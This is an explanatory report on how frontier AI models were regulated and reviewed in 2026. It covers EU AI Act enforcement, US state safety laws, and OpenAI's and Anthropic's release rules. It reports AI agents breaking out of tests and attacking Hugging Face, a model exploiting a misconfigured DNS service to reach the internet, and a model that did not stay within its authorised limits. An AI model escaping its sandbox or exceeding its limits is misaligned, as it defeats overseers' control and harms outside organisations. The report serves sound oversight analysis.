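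None of this requires a developer to get approval before release. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that a planned model will cross the threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. It trains and tests the model over the summer, decides that the risks are acceptable and starts selling it on 1 October. The AI Office doesn't have to reply at any point, and the developer can launch without hearing from it.

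If the Commission has doubts, it can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

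Under Article 101, a developer can face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying rules, refusing access or giving misleading answers. A further regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August 2026. It sets out how developers must provide access, how the Commission picks its experts, and how an accused company can see the case file and respond.

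Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 sets no date for an evaluation, but it also doesn't require every model to pass a routine test before sale.

The Commission has formal powers to require reports, inspect documents, test models and stop their sale. The American testing centre can do only what companies agree to, but it often examines models before release, whereas European officials usually start by reviewing a document.

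### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or when a risk is low enough to accept. Independent experts supplied these details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Only the safety and security chapter, one of three, concerns systemic risk. Article 55 requires a developer that doesn't adhere to the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

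A developer that signs begins with a safety framework, which describes how it will find, measure and reduce systemic risks in all its frontier models. The framework lists the points in training and use at which staff will run quick tests, the levels of danger that would change the company's plans, and who is responsible for each decision. The company has to send the framework to the AI Office within five business days of completing it and reassess it at least every 12 months.

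Before each release the developer carries out a full risk assessment. It must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but has more discretion over whether they count as systemic. The Commission's public account is broader. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights with the other four risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

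For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities and guard against the model hiding them. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with limits it set in its framework.

The developer of the flaw-finding model imagined earlier might define one level for finding known types of flaw, a higher one for finding new flaws in well-tested software, and a third for breaking into a defended network without human help. If the model reaches the middle level, the developer might accept the risk only if it filters hacking requests and limits access to vetted users. The law firm BCLP lists staged access, cleaning the training data and changing the model's behaviour among the Code's examples of mitigation. The company has promised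 not to proceed if the remaining risk is still too high.

The company sets the limits, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. It must leave a margin for error and, according to the law firm Kennedys, be able to show why the remaining risks are acceptable. But the Act does not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

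The Code therefore also requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It can also do without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The similarity exception spares developers from repeating expensive tests for a minor update, but a new version can behave worse than its predecessor in ways that only a thorough test would reveal, as happened with GPT-6 Astra in Britain.

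Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described outside testing as a duty under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Recital 114 of the Act accepts internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", and the firmer commitment to outside testing is in the Code. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could try to show that its own tests are adequate.

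The developer records the results in a model report, along with the tests, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before officials see the complete evidence. The developer must update the report if its reasons for going ahead no longer hold, and generally every six months for its most capable models.

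After release, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

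The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Who signed, and who didn't

According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

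Meta is still subject to the Act but has to build its own case for compliance. CSET expects the Code's signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that build their own case. xAI called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation but still accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks.

### From the Draghi report to the Omnibus

The campaign to lighten European rules drew much of its authority from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In his September 2024 report for the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, he counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that this approach held back innovation. He gave the computing threshold in the AI Act as an example, noting that some leading models already exceeded it. This is an odd objection, because the threshold was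 designed to catch leading models, but it does serve as a warning that a fixed number becomes outdated.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. It would not have required review before release, but the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to test carefully, and the withdrawal weakened that reason. Some of that incentive remains because the EU's revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

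The larger change was the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Office's new powers began. It gives companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In September 2025, Draghi had called for a pause on the high-risk rules, while crediting the Code of Practice with clarifying responsibilities.

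| Rule | Date before the Omnibus | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on most high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on new systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce the duties on models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Deadline for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
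| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

One of the postponed duties requires certain organisations that use high-risk AI, for example to decide who gets a service, to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty now applies from December 2027, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft form until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Until the duty applies, people turned down for a loan by a badly designed system have less protection than they would have had under the Act's original timetable.

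The Omnibus kept the timetable for systemic-risk models and gave the AI Office more to supervise. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that when one company makes a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the office is now the only supervisor of both. This spares companies from dealing with several national authorities and allows one team to follow a risk from the model into the product.

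The grace period for older models predates the Omnibus. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The most capable models of 2026 were all released after that cutoff, so the grace period matters less for systemic risk than its length suggests.

### Four months of enforcement

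The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler represents model providers and was closer to the events. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

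According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen called the requests binding and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received them. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For models, however, Article 101 also allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so the recipients would have been unwise to treat an answer as optional.

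Much of the correspondence concerned the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control. Virkkunen told its members that the requests covered, among other things, whether companies ran their models in environments the models couldn't escape.

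On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the answers arrived on 24 November.

The questions exposed a weakness in incident reporting. A five-day deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident is of little use if that takes months. In July, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the attacks before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By November, Virkkunen was saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, because the companies sometimes don't know what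 their agents are doing. Both statements can be true, since there were several incidents.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (4 December). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company at that point.

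### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The first case may depend on whether an exemption applies. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion covers the escaped agents, since the companies were running tests when the attacks happened. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test and affects the European market.

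The official's reading makes practical sense, because a company shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility for a real break-in by calling it an experiment. But under that reading, the AI Office could still say little about a dangerous test that happened to stay contained.

Bloomberg's sources describe another route, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this because it mentions risks from development, but a general exemption for work done before a model reaches the market could override that wording. The Commission's case would be easier if one of the models was already on the market at the time.

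If the lawyers are right, a European regulator could examine the safety case for a finished model but have no say over the months of testing before it.

### Too heavy or too weak?

Industry complains mainly about the burden. In July 2025 leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, for models as well as high-risk uses. They objected to unclear and overlapping rules. CSET's judgement that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" supports the complaint about burden. A developer needs specialist testers, stronger security and staff to maintain the reports, and must finish much of this work before it earns anything from the model.

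The complaint is stronger for high-risk uses than for frontier models. A small firm selling recruitment software faced a deadline before the standards it needed were ready. The safety chapter applies to only a limited number of companies, most of which can afford the work, and Mistral signed it despite the letter. METR (2025) has put a complete framework into the public domain, so newcomers don't have to write their own from scratch. The complaint is strongest for companies whose models took just over 10²⁵ operations to train, because they take on duties designed for the leading companies while their models fall further behind.

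Civil society groups worry that the EU is diluting its AI rules. The postponed dates for high-risk uses support that worry, but they are weak evidence of dilution for frontier models, where the duties and powers arrived on schedule. The groups' better argument is that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, as The Future Society and two other groups say in an open letter summarised by Uuk. These three groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers.

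Before the AI Office's full powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. These staff have to read long technical reports from the world's richest developers, and they may also have to test the models. The Commission has added a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

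Insiders and customers can help fill the gap by reporting violations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with model developers, and another for companies that build on their models. The general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties on models, so a member of the public who suspects a frontier model is unsafe can't use it to report a breach of Article 55.

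Before the powers took effect, campaigners urged the Commission to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups involved, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission sent requests within a month, which is a reasonable start. It is hard to predict whether it will go further against American companies, because President Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. A delay until January wouldn't by itself show that the threat had worked, since the companies' answers arrived only ten days before Bloomberg's report.

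## Which review duties have US states kept, and can federal policy remove them?

Federal review is voluntary, so an American developer's mandatory duties come from the states. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most serious dangers of frontier models. All three laws require large developers to publish their safety rules, report serious incidents and tell officials about risks from models they use internally. Legislators in California and New York had first voted for a stronger measure, a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, but neither ban took effect.

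### What California gave up

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would have banned a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model for anything much beyond training and testing.

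The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing the state's prior approval, and the attorney general could have sued afterwards for penalties, damages or a court order.

Before training a model, a developer also needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and a way to shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. From 2026, it would also have needed an outside audit every year.

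Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has no release ban, shutdown duty or audit requirement. The audit requirement was dropped late. One version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

A small part of the ban survives in the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. Suppose the maker of the flaw-finding model promises in its framework that only vetted users will get any model that can break into a defended network by itself. If it then sells such a model to everyone, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Without that promise, the company could sell the model to everyone and not break SB 53, as long as it described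 the danger honestly.

A developer can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so on a plain reading it could loosen a limit and release the model before publishing either.

The best argument for dropping the ban is that nobody can define an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophe in advance, so a developer might learn what it means only in court. But courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products, and SB 1047 gave them some guidance, such as how a developer's precautions compared with those of others with equally powerful models. SB 53's main weakness is that the company chooses its own limits, though this also makes the law easier to plan around.

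### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest clauses in two stages. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required annual audits and protected employees who reported dangers. Legislators removed both clauses before first passing the bill. The version they passed, the second amended print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still banned deployment that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

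Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) made the agreed changes, repealing the original article, including the ban, and replacing it with one based largely on California's law. Hochul signed the changes on 27 March 2026.

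| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Published safety rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Internal use | Covered by the ban | Regular summaries to the state | Covered by the ban | Regular summaries to the state |
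| Section protecting whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start of main duties | Never | 1 January 2026 | Replaced before it began | 1 January 2027 |

Both states kept publication and incident reporting, but only California kept whistleblower protections, in a narrower form. SB 1047 would have protected all employees and many contractors. SB 53's own protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority even if the company has broken no rule. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

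A programmer elsewhere in the company can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but would find it harder to safely report a danger that breaks no law. In New York, even a safety researcher has to rely on laws other than RAISE.

The penalties shrank most between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047's highest penalties would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the limit would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for the next. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost to train. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would risk up to 0.2% of that revenue per violation, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act.

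### What the laws require now

Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

As first passed, RAISE instead set a threshold of $100 million in spending on training computation. The switch to a sales threshold helps a young company with rich investors and few customers. It could spend a billion dollars training a model and still be exempt from most of the duties until the year after its sales passed the limit.

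Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report with a new or substantially modified model, giving the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the full version for five years. Developers can publish the report at the same time as they release the model, so neither state gets time to read it first.

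The duty to report incidents is less strict than its deadlines suggest, especially New York's 72 hours, because incidents are defined narrowly. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

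The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is hard to fit into this definition. If nobody was injured and the damage stayed below $1 billion, only the fourth kind could apply, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill would have covered the attack more easily, because both counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The final laws spare companies from reporting every malfunction, but they can leave officials unaware of near misses that would warn them of more serious incidents.

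California lets a large developer replace the quarterly schedule for its internal-use summaries with another reasonable schedule by informing the state. In New York, the state must agree to the change.

New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement must give names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office can ask for more information and make rules requiring further reports, but the law gives it no power to reject a filing because the model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

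SB 53 has applied for almost a year, but outsiders have little official evidence of how well it works. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and doing so requires a lawsuit, so a fine would become public, but a missing report might not. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and annual summaries of incidents, with companies' names removed, are not required until January 2027.

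### Audits return in Illinois and California

Illinois restored one of the clauses that the other two states had dropped, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its other provisions follow the other two states' laws. As in New York, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The maximum penalties are also the same, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

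The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could get an excellent audit by following it. The audit is still useful for detecting a company that publishes strong rules but ignores them, because officials who receive only summaries would struggle to notice.

A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The ban on financial interests should keep out an auditor who owns shares in the developer. It does less to stop fees from influencing the auditor, because the developer hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

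California chose a voluntary scheme. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a category of approved assessors called independent verification organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says they must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify them, according to the office's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

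California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, but California doesn't require developers to hire one. Illinois requires an audit and bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer. A developer could use a California-certified organisation for its Illinois audit if that organisation also met the Illinois rules.

Independence involves more than money, and a rule about share ownership would miss an auditor's dependence on a developer for tools. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to the article on McNerney's site. OpenAI provided the access free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as the attackers. METR needed the access to do the work, and accepting it doesn't show that METR softened its findings. But a smaller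 auditor could hardly afford that sum, and a developer that pays for the tools can decide how much an auditor gets to examine.

### How Washington could override the states

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 followed a failed attempt in Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI laws.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and reduced federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Neither method repeals a state law. The Constitution and valid federal law override conflicting state laws, but a president's instructions to his own officials don't by themselves count as either.

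The Justice Department therefore has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with an act of Congress or with the Constitution. A conflict with an act of Congress is difficult to show because Congress has created no review duties for frontier models, so there is little for SB 53 or RAISE to contradict. The department could instead argue that these laws burden trade between states, or force companies to speak by making them publish their views on risk. The speech argument would be stronger against the public reports than against confidential incident reports to officials, so a partial victory could end the public reports while officials still receive the confidential ones.

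Withholding broadband money puts pressure on a state, but its AI law stays in force unless the legislature repeals or weakens it. So far the threat hasn't stopped states from enacting new laws. Hochul signed RAISE soon after the order, Illinois followed in July, and California added its two audit laws in September. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the Illinois law as broadly bipartisan. The order may still have made some legislators more cautious, though Hochul's published reason for weakening RAISE was that the bill wasn't specific enough.

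Federal contracts could also remove some duties under SB 53, which doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Pentagon bought a model on terms that forbade the company to publish its risk assessments, those terms could override part of the company's duty under Californian law without a lawsuit or a vote in Congress. The clause sensibly spares companies from having to break one legal obligation to meet another, but it also lets a federal agency and a willing developer agree to keep some information from the public. RAISE had a similar clause when legislators introduced it, but the final text doesn't.

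A federal statute could do much more, but the stalled Great American AI Act suggests that a bill can fail because of how much state law it would override, even if it offers some federal duties in return.

The November elections didn't directly change any of this. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and any bill the old Congress hasn't passed by then expires. Supporters of an override would have to reintroduce it after companies had begun complying with the state laws.

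### Fifty rulebooks or none

Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. Each of the fifty states could set its own deadline, form and definition of a dangerous model, and a developer would have to satisfy all of them because it can't easily release a separate model for each state. The strictest state, where most Americans can't vote, would in effect set the rule for the whole country. Legal fees would be a minor expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a company that had just passed the revenue threshold.

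California and Illinois evidently accept some of this argument, because both prevent their cities from making separate rules. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois goes further and reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The three state laws on frontier models so far, however, are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a common regulatory model, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". A company can usually comply by following the strictest version. Reporting an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one audit a year is enough because only Illinois requires one. The remaining burden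 is mostly duplicate filing and the risk that the laws will diverge, which could happen faster if New York's office writes new rules.

Defenders of the state laws also point out that federal review and the audits promised in the White House accord are both voluntary. If Congress cancelled the state duties without replacing them, a developer could stop publishing its safety framework the next day. The argument for a single rulebook supports replacing the state laws with a federal law much more than it supports just removing them.

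SB 53 and RAISE already allow each state to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. The federal standard can be set by law, regulation or guidance document, so a federal agency could spare companies some duplicate reporting by writing guidance, without waiting for Congress or going to court.

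## How much of the review can be left to developers and outside auditors?

Even where the law requires a review, as in California and the European Union, the developer runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. Large developers have written rules for that decision. Since September 2026, several American developers have also promised to let outsiders check how well their safeguards work.

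### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

Under a typical release rule, the company defines a level of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model at that level needs. Designated people then decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company publishes a report on the model. OpenAI first published its rule, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

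A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting to be sure, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

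On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and explained why it still considered the model fit for release. In a jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but refusals alone are weak protection. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. OpenAI therefore adds filters outside the model and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

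OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack without being asked, by placing decoy targets around the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. But Astra did attack outsiders in AISI's simulations, which used different tasks. A company that builds a test around its last accident may fix that failure and miss a similar one, which is a good reason to have someone else test the model too.

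OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Ordinary users got a version with extra checks. OpenAI warned that the checks could interrupt legitimate work, even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber features at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme.

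A Critical rating therefore changes the terms of a release but doesn't forbid one. In November OpenAI gave another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers who do authorised security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. If OpenAI had refused to use or release any Critical model, attackers might have found some of those flaws first.

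Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The Astra announcement doesn't name anyone who took part in the decision. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it gave no figure for how much risk it would accept. Outsiders can check some of the test results, but they can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

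### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do, with narrow exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. In later ones, Anthropic said it might lower the safeguards it required if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures. It dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on public Risk Reports and published plans for improving its safety work.

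Anthropic narrowed its promise to stop development because of competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Critics answer that the leading companies are rarely far apart, so a promise that applies only when Anthropic has a large lead will seldom apply. Anthropic would also judge for itself how large its lead was.

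Anthropic's argument is strong against a long pause by one company but weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which OpenAI managed in August without losing its place among the leaders. OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If several companies have such exceptions, one reckless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

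Without a firm promise to pause, the public depends more on Anthropic to report accurately when a model reaches one of its thresholds. METR checked one such report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with the danger that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

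METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

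The range of estimates is wide enough that reasonable people could disagree, so none of this shows that Anthropic was dishonest. But Anthropic decides which estimate counts under its own policy, and a low estimate is more convenient for it.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company admitted to "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had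 halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, a model in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses, and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI had to stop again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

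It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. This is the best evidence that a developer can hold back a valuable product without being ordered to. The developer may have lost little, though, since AISI was already reporting results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December.

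The pauses are weaker evidence that company rules work. OpenAI paused training after an accident and admitted that it needed to go beyond the Preparedness Framework. The company's monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. It announced stronger network isolation on 18 August, but a model still reached the internet a month later.

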